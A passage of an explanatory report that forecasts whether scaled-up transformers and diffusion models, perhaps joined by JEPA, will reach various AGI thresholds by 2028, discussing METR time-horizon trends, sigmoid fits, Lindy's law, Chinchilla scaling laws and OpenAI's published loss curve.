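# Will scaled-up transformers and diffusion models, perhaps with JEPA added, be capable enough by 2028?

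## What is being forecast, and the terms it needs

Two designs account for most of the AI that people use in 2026. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, underlies the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Diffusion models generate much of the world's synthetic images and video. Developers have improved both largely by scaling, which means building bigger networks and training them on more data with more computing power. Some researchers expect scaled-up versions to reach a high level of ability by 2028. Others expect them to level off first, and think a different design will have to replace or at least join them. The best-known candidate is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which the computer scientist Yann LeCun champions.

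Who is right depends a good deal on the wording. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought current systems were "nowhere near" human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that AI was already beginning to surpass it. Both were talking about much the same generation of models. In the podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (Google DeepMind, 2025), Legg, who helped to popularise the term AGI, says that people who expect AGI in three years and people who expect it in fifteen are often using different definitions, and that in some cases he agrees with them about what will happen.

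### How a transformer language model works

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of OpenAI's *gpt oss*, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, has 201,088 tokens. The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

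Attention is the step in each layer that moves information between tokens. For each token, the layer computes three vectors, called the query, key and value. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and those before it, converts the scores into weights, and takes the weighted sum of the values. In "the cat that the dogs chased was tired", attention can carry the information that "cat" is singular to the point where the model chooses between "was" and "were". Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. gpt-oss has 64 heads per layer, and a learned term allows any head to give almost no weight to any of the tokens. A model's context window is the amount of text it can use at once. For gpt-oss, this is 131,072 tokens, about the length of a novel.

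A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how it carries out all these steps. Large models have hundreds of billions of them, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 survey by the AI news site Transformer. Pretraining sets the parameters' values. The developer feeds in trillions of tokens of text, the model predicts each next token, and an algorithm called gradient descent slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have made the true token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer for each prediction is the token that comes next.

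The loss measures how well this has gone. For N tokens of text that the model did not train on, it is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(true token | the tokens before it)

A model that spread its guesses evenly over the gpt-oss vocabulary would have a loss of ln 201,088, or about 12.2. One that typically gave the true token a one-in-four chance would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is 4 in the second case, meaning the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, but a forecast of loss is not yet a forecast of ability. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, from 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked Legg what a lower loss makes a model better at, and by how much, and Legg called it a hard question.

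Pretraining produces a model that can continue text but does not reliably follow instructions or finish a job. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning (RL). The model makes several attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. At first people did most of the scoring, but increasingly the tasks have answers that a computer can check, such as whether code runs or a proof holds. Transformer's survey credits this kind of RL with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but says most of what models know still comes from pretraining. The parameters stay fixed after training. A model can use whatever is in its context window, but a week of experience on a job does not change its parameters.

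Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model. Users can increase it by letting the model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or by running many attempts and keeping the best. The same model can give quite different results with different amounts of inference compute, so a claim about what a model can do is incomplete without that amount.

A diffusion model trains on examples with added noise. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) describes the network as learning which way to move a noisy example to make it less noisy. To generate an image, a video or a passage of text, the model starts from pure noise or masked tokens and repeats that step until the result is clean.

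A JEPA uses an encoder to compress its input into an abstract representation and a predictor to predict the representation of whatever is missing or comes next, without reproducing the input itself. LeCun argues that most of the detail in a video is unpredictable, so a model does better to discard that detail than to predict pixels.

The boundary of "scaled-up transformers" is therefore unclear. LeCun holds that a language model which produces many candidates for a separate network to rate is no longer a pure language model. Legg told Patel that learning specific facts quickly would probably need a change of architecture. In the later podcast he sketched one that puts new information in a retrieval store and gradually moves it into the weights through further training. In an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, Hassabis was sure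 that large pretrained models would be a key component of AGI, and unsure only whether they would be the whole of it. It is more useful to count a system as a scaled-up transformer as long as its core is a pretrained transformer, whatever memory, search or tools its developers attach, than to count every addition as a new architecture. By that stricter standard the scaling camp would already be wrong, since developers add RL to all the leading models. Adding a JEPA module to a system with a transformer core would make it a transformer with JEPA added, and only a system with a different core would be a replacement.

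### What "capable enough" can mean

Five thresholds cover most of what forecasters have in mind. They run roughly from weakest to strongest, although a system could meet them out of order.

Legg's "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". It doesn't have to find the successor to quantum theory, because the typical person couldn't either. Legg would first give the system a battery of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which researchers know how people typically perform, and the system would have to pass every one. A team with access to the system's internals would then have a month or two to find any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot. If the team found nothing, Legg would call the system AGI for practical purposes. This test is harder than the word "minimal" suggests, because a system could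 fail it on a simple task. Legg's examples of failure in December 2025 included judging which of two cars is bigger when one is further away, and counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram. Newer models may well manage both, but they would still fail if the team found another gap of the same kind.

*A Definition of AGI* offers a graded alternative. It sets the bar at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", divides cognition into ten domains taken from an established psychological theory, and adapts human psychometric tests to each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory storage an especially weak spot. The percentage shows progress that a pass-or-fail test would hide, but a system could reach a high total and still fail Legg's test because it scored zero in one domain.

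Doing most knowledge work demands more skill, because most professions require things that a typical adult cannot do, like drafting a merger agreement. The usual definitions are economic. The one that Irpan, a robot-learning researcher, used in 2024 is AI that "matches or exceeds humans at almost all (95%+) economically valuable work". AI could meet it by doing all the work of 95% of people, or 95% of everyone's work. Irpan's definition includes plumbing and nursing, whereas the knowledge-work threshold covers only what a person can do at a computer and requires "most" of that work rather than 95%. A fair trial would give a representative sample of paid tasks both to the AI and to people who do them for a living, and compare the results. Job losses would be a poor guide, because firms adopt technology slowly. Kahn cites an estimate by the IT company Cognizant that the AI of January 2026 could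 already unlock about $4.5 trillion of US labour productivity, and its chief executive's remark that most businesses had not done the restructuring needed to get it. Because a 95% standard also allows gaps in ability, a system could meet it and fail Legg's test.

There is no agreed definition of automated AI research. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, came close to one on a Davos panel, transcribed by the newsletter A Letter a Day, when he named "code and increasingly research" as the key driver of the speed of progress. A workable criterion is that a lab's AI can choose, code, run and interpret experiments well enough that the lab would not slow down if its human researchers left. AI that only makes those researchers faster does not meet this criterion. The threshold covers a narrow range of work, much of it code and mathematics, which suit RL best because results can be checked automatically,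 so it could be met before the broader threshold for knowledge work. It gets attention because AI might then speed up its own improvement, though Amodei listed chips and training time as limits that would remain.

Hassabis's standard is much higher. He told Kantrowitz that an AGI must be able to show "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all". It must be able not only to prove a conjecture but also to come up with a breakthrough conjecture, a new theory of physics or a new genre of art, and to do this across every domain. Legg calls much the same level "full AGI". Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes Hassabis's proposed "Einstein Test", which would train a system on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Passing would show a lot about the system's ability in physics but little about its ability in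 painting. Failing would also be hard to interpret, since a model trained only on writing from before 1911 would have far less to learn from than modern models do. Kantrowitz objected that a system with all these abilities would be superintelligent. Hassabis replied that individual humans have had them, so the human brain is evidently sufficient. That is true of each ability separately, but no one has had the abilities of both Einstein and Mozart, so a single system with both would exceed any person who has lived.

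LeCun judges AI by what it can do in the physical world. At Davos, he said that systems can pass the bar exam and write code, and yet "we don't have domestic robots" or level-five self-driving cars, which could drive anywhere a person could. In 2024, according to *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he said that AI systems cannot "learn to drive in 20 hours like any 17-year old", or learn in one go to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, as a ten-year-old can. Competence and speed of learning are separate demands. Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers competently after more than 200 million miles on the road and billions in simulation, by the count in Transformer's survey, so they are competent but learned very slowly. To meet LeCun's test in full, a system would have to learn an unfamiliar physical task with about as much practice as a person needs.

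LeCun's test is not obviously harder than Hassabis's on its own, since children can pass the dishwasher part. The strongest threshold requires both LeCun's test and the full cognitive list. Hassabis combines them, and told Kantrowitz that AGI should also have physical intelligence, citing elite athletes as the example.

### What "by 2028" can mean

"By 2028" can mean before 1 January 2028 or by the end of that year. Counting from early December 2026, the first deadline is under 13 months away and the second nearly 25. Exponential growth makes this difference large, since a quantity that doubles every six months grows about 4.5-fold in 13 months and about 18-fold in 25.

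Published forecasts switch between the two meanings. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* gives Legg's date both as "by 2028" and as roughly two years from December 2025, which is the very end of 2027. Hassabis said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away. Free Press Journal calculated this as 2028 or 2029, while Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) gives only the earlier year in its headline. Two years from October 2026 is October 2028, so the headline matches only the early end of his range, and only if "by 2028" includes nearly all of 2028.

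### Where the best models stand in December 2026

The strongest publicly available models include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows new releases closely, placed Astra slightly behind Fable on various benchmarks. Such models work for hours at a stretch and hand parts of a job to subagents. In January, Kahn reported that AI had begun to tackle unproved conjectures in mathematics. Yet even the newest models can show surprisingly poor judgment. Willison quotes a reviewer, Theo Browne, who asked Astra for a new level of the video game Outer Wilds. Two hours in, it stopped to ask which of two cryptically named video files one of its own subagents should write to. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis said in April that models do not learn continuously from new experience, lose track of information over long tasks, and make elementary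 mistakes in logic. Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI have nonetheless said that AGI is already here. Legg called that premature in September, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, and still described minimal AGI, the lowest of the five thresholds, as yet to come.

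## The S-curve argument: when does exponential progress level off?

Whether AI passes any of the five thresholds by 2028 depends on how long its recent rate of improvement lasts. Much of the argument about this concerns a chart from METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, that plots the time horizon of each leading model. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 131 days since 2023.

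Nothing grows exponentially forever, so the trend must eventually flatten into an S-curve, or sigmoid. People who doubt that AI will be capable enough by 2028 often cite this, but it supports their view only if the curve flattens soon and below the capability required.

### Why nobody can read the ceiling off early data

The standard S-curve is the logistic. For a quantity h that starts at h0, it is

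h(t) = K / (1 + (K/h0 − 1)e^(−rt))

where K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate when h is far below K. At any moment the proportional growth rate is r(1 − h/K). At 1% of the ceiling, then, growth has slowed by 1%, and at half the ceiling it has slowed by half. That halfway point is the inflection, after which h adds less each month than it did the month before.

Suppose a time horizon starts at 1 hour and at first doubles every 4 months. Its value in hours, with and without a ceiling, is:

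| Months elapsed | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,024 hours | Ceiling of 32 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 7.95 | 6.56 |
| 20 | 32 | 31 | 16 |
| 40 | 1,024 | 512 | 31 |

After a year, a ceiling of 1,024 hours (about half a working year) lowers the horizon by less than 1% compared with exponential growth without a ceiling. Nobody measures horizons that precisely. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. Even the 32-hour ceiling, which lowers the horizon by 18% after a year, would be undetectable with that much uncertainty. By the time that ceiling halves the horizon, at about 20 months, growth has already reached its inflection point.

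This is why METR does not fit a logistic to its data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when all the data come from the left side of the curve, small differences in the data produce very different ceilings. A Bayesian reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves, including one that saturates, and found that all four fit equally well, though their forecasts differed by years. The horizon reaches 125 years of human work between mid-2031 and late 2033 if its logarithm rises in a straight line, and between mid-2028 and early 2032 if its logarithm follows a quadratic.

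Forecasters know the recent growth rate much better. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case.

Not knowing the ceiling, K, also affects the forecast date less than one might expect, because doubling K delays the inflection by only about one doubling time. In the example, one ceiling is 32 times the other, but the inflections are only 20 months apart. Growth at this pace would pass its inflection by the end of 2028, 25 months away, only if the ceiling were less than about 77 times today's level. Someone who predicts a plateau by then is making a fairly specific claim about K and needs a reason for it that doesn't come from the curve.

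Some plateaus reflect the limits of the test rather than the model. The blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* points out that many charts of "exponential" progress show percentage scores, which cannot exceed 100. An exponential fitted to GDPval, a test built from professional work tasks, would have passed 100% in about April 2026. The post is right that such curves are absurd and that a logistic fits better. But scores flatten near 100% because few questions are left to get right, so the flattening doesn't show how the model would do on harder ones. Time horizons have no such maximum in principle, but METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its suite contained too few tasks that the best models failed.

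### Stacked S-curves

Technologies often advance through a series of S-curves. One technique improves quickly, then slows as it nears its limit, and engineers replace it with another whose limit is higher. If each new technique arrives as the last one flattens, the overall trend can stay close to exponential for a long time even though each technique levels off.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives airspeed records as an example. He counts three or four generations of engine, starting with propellers and turbojets and ending with ramjets, which reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h. Nobody then had enough economic reason or support from regulators to develop something faster, and the record still stands.

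Language models have probably been through at least one such handover, from improving mostly through pretraining to improving increasingly through RL and long reasoning. The research group Epoch AI compared several ways of describing progress on three measures of ability. Two separate straight lines worked best, one for models trained to reason and one for the rest. The reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A fourth measure, built from the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI could not isolate the cause, because developers had increased RL, inference compute and the amount of written reasoning all within a few months.

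There may already be a third curve. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of pure scaling, attributes much of the progress in early 2026 to symbolic tools such as code interpreters and verifiers. This report still counts systems that use such tools as scaled-up transformers, but if Marcus is right, scaling explains less of the progress. The blog post on benchmark scores also raises the possibility that horizons have lengthened partly because developers let models run for longer, in which case budgets would limit how far horizons can grow.

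Optimists take all this to mean that another curve will come. A forecaster in 2023 who added up the known techniques and their limits would have left out reasoning models, and would have forecast too little progress. People can always see the obstacles facing today's methods more easily than they can see tomorrow's methods. Doubters answer that nothing guarantees the next technique, or its date. AI research went through two "winters", roughly 1974–80 and 1987–2000, when funding and interest fell away. (Optimists can reply that a chart of chess programs' strength barely shows them.)

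The picture of stacked S-curves can't settle whether progress will level off before 2028, because it contains no estimate of how often new techniques arrive. A forecast to 2028 depends mostly on that timing. If gains from RL flattened in 2027 and its successor arrived in 2031, the long-run trend might look smooth in hindsight, but the forecast would still have failed.

### Fitting sigmoids to METR's data

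Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) tried to show in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a plateau was already in sight. They used METR's results for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

Ge and colleagues first fitted a single logistic curve to time horizon against release date. METR had tried a sigmoid in its original paper and placed the inflection far in the future, but Ge and colleagues placed it on 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint appeared. That is a strong claim, because a logistic levels off at twice its height at the inflection. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. Interpolating between them gives about 1 hour 43 minutes on 6 June, and so a ceiling of roughly 3.4 hours.

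The two teams got different answers partly because they measured errors differently. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. The early models hardly affect that fit, because their horizons were seconds or a few minutes, and even a tenfold error is a small number of minutes. The last few models determine the curve almost entirely, and between late 2024 and late 2025 their horizons happened to rise in a roughly straight line, like the middle of a sigmoid.

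Their second formula separates two sources of ability:

h = γ1 × b(d) × (1 + γ2 × r(d))

Here d is the release date, b is base ability (from pretraining and other training that does not target reasoning), r is reasoning ability, and γ1 and γ2 are fitted constants. For models without reasoning, r is zero. The formula multiplies b and r because reasoning amplifies what the base model can do and is useless without a good one. When b and r are both sigmoids, the fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning, the latter a year after the single logistic's.

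A theorem supports the idea that growth of this kind can look exponential for a while and then stop. It concerns a product of k sigmoids whose inflections are evenly spaced, at least 2 units apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα), where σ(x) = e^x/(1 + e^x) and α ≥ 2

Before x = 0, all k factors grow together, and f rises like e^(kx). Each time a factor levels off, the growth rate falls by about one, so in the middle stretch f is roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²). Beyond the last inflection, at x = kα, f lies between 1/4 and 1, so it can at most quadruple from there.

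The theorem fits METR's history less well than it first appears to. A sigmoid's proportional growth rate always falls, so that of a product of sigmoids does too. But METR's horizons grew faster after 2023 than before. The fitted formula can reproduce this because its "1 +" term keeps reasoning from contributing much until r is large, but the theorem drops that term. The theorem shows that the product of a finite set of sigmoids eventually levels off, but it doesn't show whether there are only two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their formula has a plateau built in unless a new breakthrough arrives, and they leave it to people who know the field to judge how likely one is.

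On the data used for fitting, both sigmoid models had lower error than METR's exponential. The mean squared error was 27 for the single logistic, 204 for the base-and-reasoning formula with sigmoids, and 340 for METR's exponential. Since METR's horizons are in minutes, the typical misses are about 5, 14 and 18 minutes. Replacing the two sigmoids in the base-and-reasoning formula with flexible splines raised its mean squared error to 512, and replacing them with exponentials raised it to 2,875.

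These numbers are poor evidence about the future. They all measure fit to the data used to fit the curves, and the single logistic scored best on the quantity it was chosen to minimise. The base-and-reasoning formula also has more free parameters than METR's line. Ge and colleagues make these objections themselves. They add that the multiplication is an assumption still to be validated, that two components are probably too few, and that continued exponential growth is "a plausible viewpoint". Their stated aim was to show that exponential forecasts are fragile. The version at the machine-learning conference ICML has a more confident title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still claims that the inflection has passed, and calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

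### How the next models compared

The single logistic, with its implied ceiling of 3.4 hours, was wrong before the preprint came out. In December 2025 METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. That model is not among the 15. METR added GPT-5.2 to its chart on 4 February 2026, at about 6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February, at 12 hours. Even the bottom of the very wide interval for Opus 4.6, 5 hours, is above the ceiling. By May the figure for Claude Mythos Preview was about 16 hours.

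METR had moved to a larger set of tasks in January, but this explains little of the gap, since the change raised the estimate for Opus 4.5 only to 5 hours 20 minutes. A less symmetrical S-curve would not have made the forecast accurate either. The Gompertz curve, for instance, has its inflection at 37% of the ceiling instead of 50%, so the same inflection point would put the ceiling at about 4.7 hours.

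Marcus objects that success half the time is a low bar, but the horizon at 80% success has grown too. The Decoder reported that it was only 27 minutes for Opus 4.5, about the same as for older models, which made a plateau at that stricter standard look possible. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives the 80% horizon of the later Mythos Preview as 4 hours.

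The base-and-reasoning formula is harder to test, because its projections stay close to METR's older exponential until about 3 July 2026. Both were already too low by February 2026. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and doubling every seven months from there gives about 4 hours by February, when the lower bound of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was 5 hours.

Under the formula, growth levels off from July, but the measurements since then do not show that, at least for work a computer can check. METR's update of 20 November, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks, is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes some abilities as still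 improving exponentially and models as weaker on tasks that need judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

Models' weak judgment could mean that judgment follows a different, lower S-curve, but only measurements over time can show a plateau. Naam has some for real research work at OpenAI, where the length of task that models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would suggest. Such work is a better place to look for flattening than METR's original tasks. But for the reasons in the worked example, a few months of slower growth are as consistent with a slower exponential as with the top of an S-curve.

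### Alexander's reply and Lindy's law

In an essay from May 2026, Alexander ranks the Pennsylvania paper first in a list of plateaus that forecasters predicted too early. Second are the solar power forecasts in the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook*, which predicted year after year that the growth of solar installations would level off, though it continued. Third are United Nations demographers, who have kept projecting that the decline in countries with falling birth rates was about to ease, while the rates have kept falling at the same pace.

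Alexander picked these cases because the forecasts failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often such forecasts fail. That would require a set of plateau forecasts chosen without knowing how they turned out. The trend in airspeed, Alexander's own example, did flatten. The cases do establish that knowing a trend must end gives a forecaster very little help in predicting when it will end.

Alexander argues that the best way to predict when a trend will level off is to understand the process behind it. For example, an epidemiologist can use the number of people still susceptible to predict where an epidemic will level off before its growth slows. When nobody understands the process, Alexander would fall back on Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has.

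The rule follows from assuming that one has come upon the trend at a random moment in its life. Say the trend has lasted a years so far and will last T in total. If the moment is random, the fraction a/T is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next s years only if T is less than a + s, which means that the fraction is greater than a/(a + s). So

P(the trend ends within s years) = 1 − a/(a + s)

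Setting s equal to a gives one half, so the median remaining life equals the age so far. In Alexander's example, the formula gives a geyser that last erupted 10 minutes ago an 86% chance of erupting in the next hour. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 880 million. Alexander dates the era of AI scaling from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old, so the chance that it ends within two more years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

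The precision of that figure is misleading. Alexander gets it by assuming a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of lasting beyond time t is proportional to 1/t^β, and admits to not knowing what this would mean for AI. The formula above assumes β = 1, for which there is no particular reason. In general, the chance that a trend of age a ends within a further time s is 1 − (a/(a + s))^β. When β = 1, the mean remaining life is infinite, so Alexander's "on average, another seven years" must refer to the median. If the mean is seven years instead, β is 2 and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 40%.

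The start date matters even more. Counting from 5 December 2026 with β = 1, the formula gives:

| Trend starts with | Age in years | Chance it ends before 1 January 2028 | Chance it ends by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer, June 2017 | 9.5 | 10% | 18% |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 7.8 | 12% | 21% |
| o1-preview, the first reasoning model, September 2024 | 2.2 | 33% | 48% |

There is a good case for the last row. Alexander's rule for a mysterious trend is to count from the last time it changed shape, which was when reasoning models arrived and progress sped up. But the formula gives the chance of any change, including another acceleration, so even 48% would overstate the chance of a plateau.

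The assumption that we are observing the AI trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People are arguing about the trend now because it has gone on long enough to become important. If trends tend to attract attention late, the formula overestimates how much longer this one will last.

Forecasters have some knowledge of the process, and Alexander doesn't claim otherwise. They know a good deal about data centres and what they cost to build, and by his account, those who model these things in detail think scaling can continue at its current rate for another few years. Knowledge of the process can also point towards a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted that the pace would drop in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizable share of computing budgets. This prediction was based on what labs spend, not on a sigmoid fit, and the forecast still gave a median of three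 years to AGI.

Lindy's law is more useful for the parts nobody can model yet, such as whether researchers will keep finding new techniques and why scaling laws hold. Alexander asks anyone who predicts a plateau to give an explicit model of AI progress or explain why they reject the Lindy default. That demand is fair, but people who predict that AI will reach a given threshold by 2028 also need to show that continuing the trend would get it there. The horizon on checkable software tasks could keep doubling through 2028 while models still fail Legg's test on some simple task that most people can do.

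## Pretraining: what scaling laws predict and what the labs' loss curves show

Forecasters can model pretraining better than any other part of AI development. Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, its training data and the computing power (compute) used to train it. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a loss curve for their own models, which labs rarely do. Outsiders can now compare the formulas with the two companies' results.

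### The scaling law and its floor

The best-known scaling law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 transformers, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain even for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure whether a writer's next word will be "big" or "large". The second term is the extra loss from too small a model, and the third is the extra loss from too little data.

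To test their conclusions, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on most benchmarks than DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used the same compute but had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the data. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.94, which is 0.25 above the floor.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so compute is C ≈ 6ND. With C fixed, making the model 1% bigger means training it on about 1% less text. The split is optimal when such a trade no longer helps, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The last two terms of the formula then stay in a fixed ratio as C grows, and both shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). Here αβ/(α+β) is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or 0.154, and 10^(−0.154) is 0.70, so ten times the compute, split optimally, removes about 30% of the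 loss above the floor. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 90 times the compute.

Suppose a model's loss is 0.25 above the floor. Three tenfold increases in compute would bring that gap to 0.18, 0.12 and 0.09. Each increase takes ten times as much compute as the one before and lowers the loss by less. A lab has to increase its compute exponentially to remove the same percentage of the gap every year, and faster than exponentially to lower the loss by the same amount every year. If its compute grows at a steady exponential rate, its loss curve should therefore flatten.

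The constants turned out to be somewhat wrong. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, mostly at Epoch AI, reconstructed the data from a figure in the paper and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. With these values, a tenfold increase in compute removes 34% of the gap instead of 30%, which hardly changes the argument. The change in the floor is a bigger problem, because it rose by 0.13, about half the distance between Chinchilla's loss and the floor under the original formula, even though both teams used the same few hundred training runs.

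A lab can also lower its loss without more compute, by improving its data or its methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the two. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text, then trained small models with different pairings of recipe and text. Losses aren't comparable between models trained on different data, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data was worth a 12-fold increase in compute, and better model design was worth a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains were mostly independent, so they can probably be multiplied, for a total of about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

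Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 operations, perhaps a millionth of what GPT-4 took, so the split between data and design may not hold for large models. They suspect that big networks have enough spare capacity to handle poor text, and that better designs mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that experiments with small models can't measure.

### Why pretraining seemed to stall from 2023 to 2025

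OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and its next clearly larger model, GPT-4.5, almost two years later, in February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since left, put GPT-4.5's pretraining compute at roughly ten times GPT-4's. GPT-4.5 knew more and wrote better, but smaller reasoning models beat it at mathematics and coding. OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and withdrew it from its API within five months. Many people concluded that scaling up pretraining would bring little further improvement.

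The stall had more ordinary causes, one of which was a shortage of chips. When GPT-4.5 came out, Altman said that OpenAI was "out of GPUs", the processors that train and run these models, and could not yet offer the model to all its paying users. Another tenfold increase in compute would have needed data centres that did not exist. RL and long reasoning offered larger gains for much less compute, so labs had little reason to wait for those data centres to be built.

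Labs also had a reason to make models smaller. Hoffmann and colleagues' optimum minimises the cost of training, but a company with hundreds of millions of users also spends heavily on running the model, and a model with more parameters costs more to run. RL adds to that cost because the model has to produce enormous numbers of attempts. Labs therefore train a small model on far more text than the optimum. Patel and Han say leading models are up to 100 times "overtrained" by this standard.

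If a lab keeps its training compute fixed but uses 100 times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter, its model has a tenth of the parameters and trains on ten times the data. By Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the loss above the floor is then about 35% higher than it could have been, and a compute-optimal model would match it with a fifth of the training compute. In return, the lab gets a model that costs around a tenth as much to run. A lab that makes this trade can improve its methods for years while its loss barely falls, so from outside its progress looks stalled.

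### OpenAI's thirteen losses

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5, in a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, and OpenAI keeps it out of the training data. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so the losses are far below Chinchilla's 1.94, and it makes no sense to compare them. Pachocki connects particular losses with particular abilities:

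| Loss | Perplexity | Model | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | A model used on open mathematics problems | Groundbreaking results |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Future models | New abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki published the figures to support a proposal that labs agree on limits to how low their losses may go. Most people paid attention to the shape of the curve, which had been shallow for years and turned steeply downwards in 2026.

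Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the curve for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They plotted loss against release date and fitted two straight lines with a breakpoint between them, which fell in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. The fitted line drops by roughly 0.07 in the three years or so before the break and by 0.12 in the nine months after it. They left an unreleased internal OpenAI model out of the fit, so the steeper slope doesn't depend on it.

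The figure of seven is rough, because the fit has to estimate two slopes, a level and a break date from about a dozen points. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's later work, the ratio is anywhere from four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The earlier slope also averages two quite different periods. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and then by less than 0.01 in the two years to the reasoning model o3.

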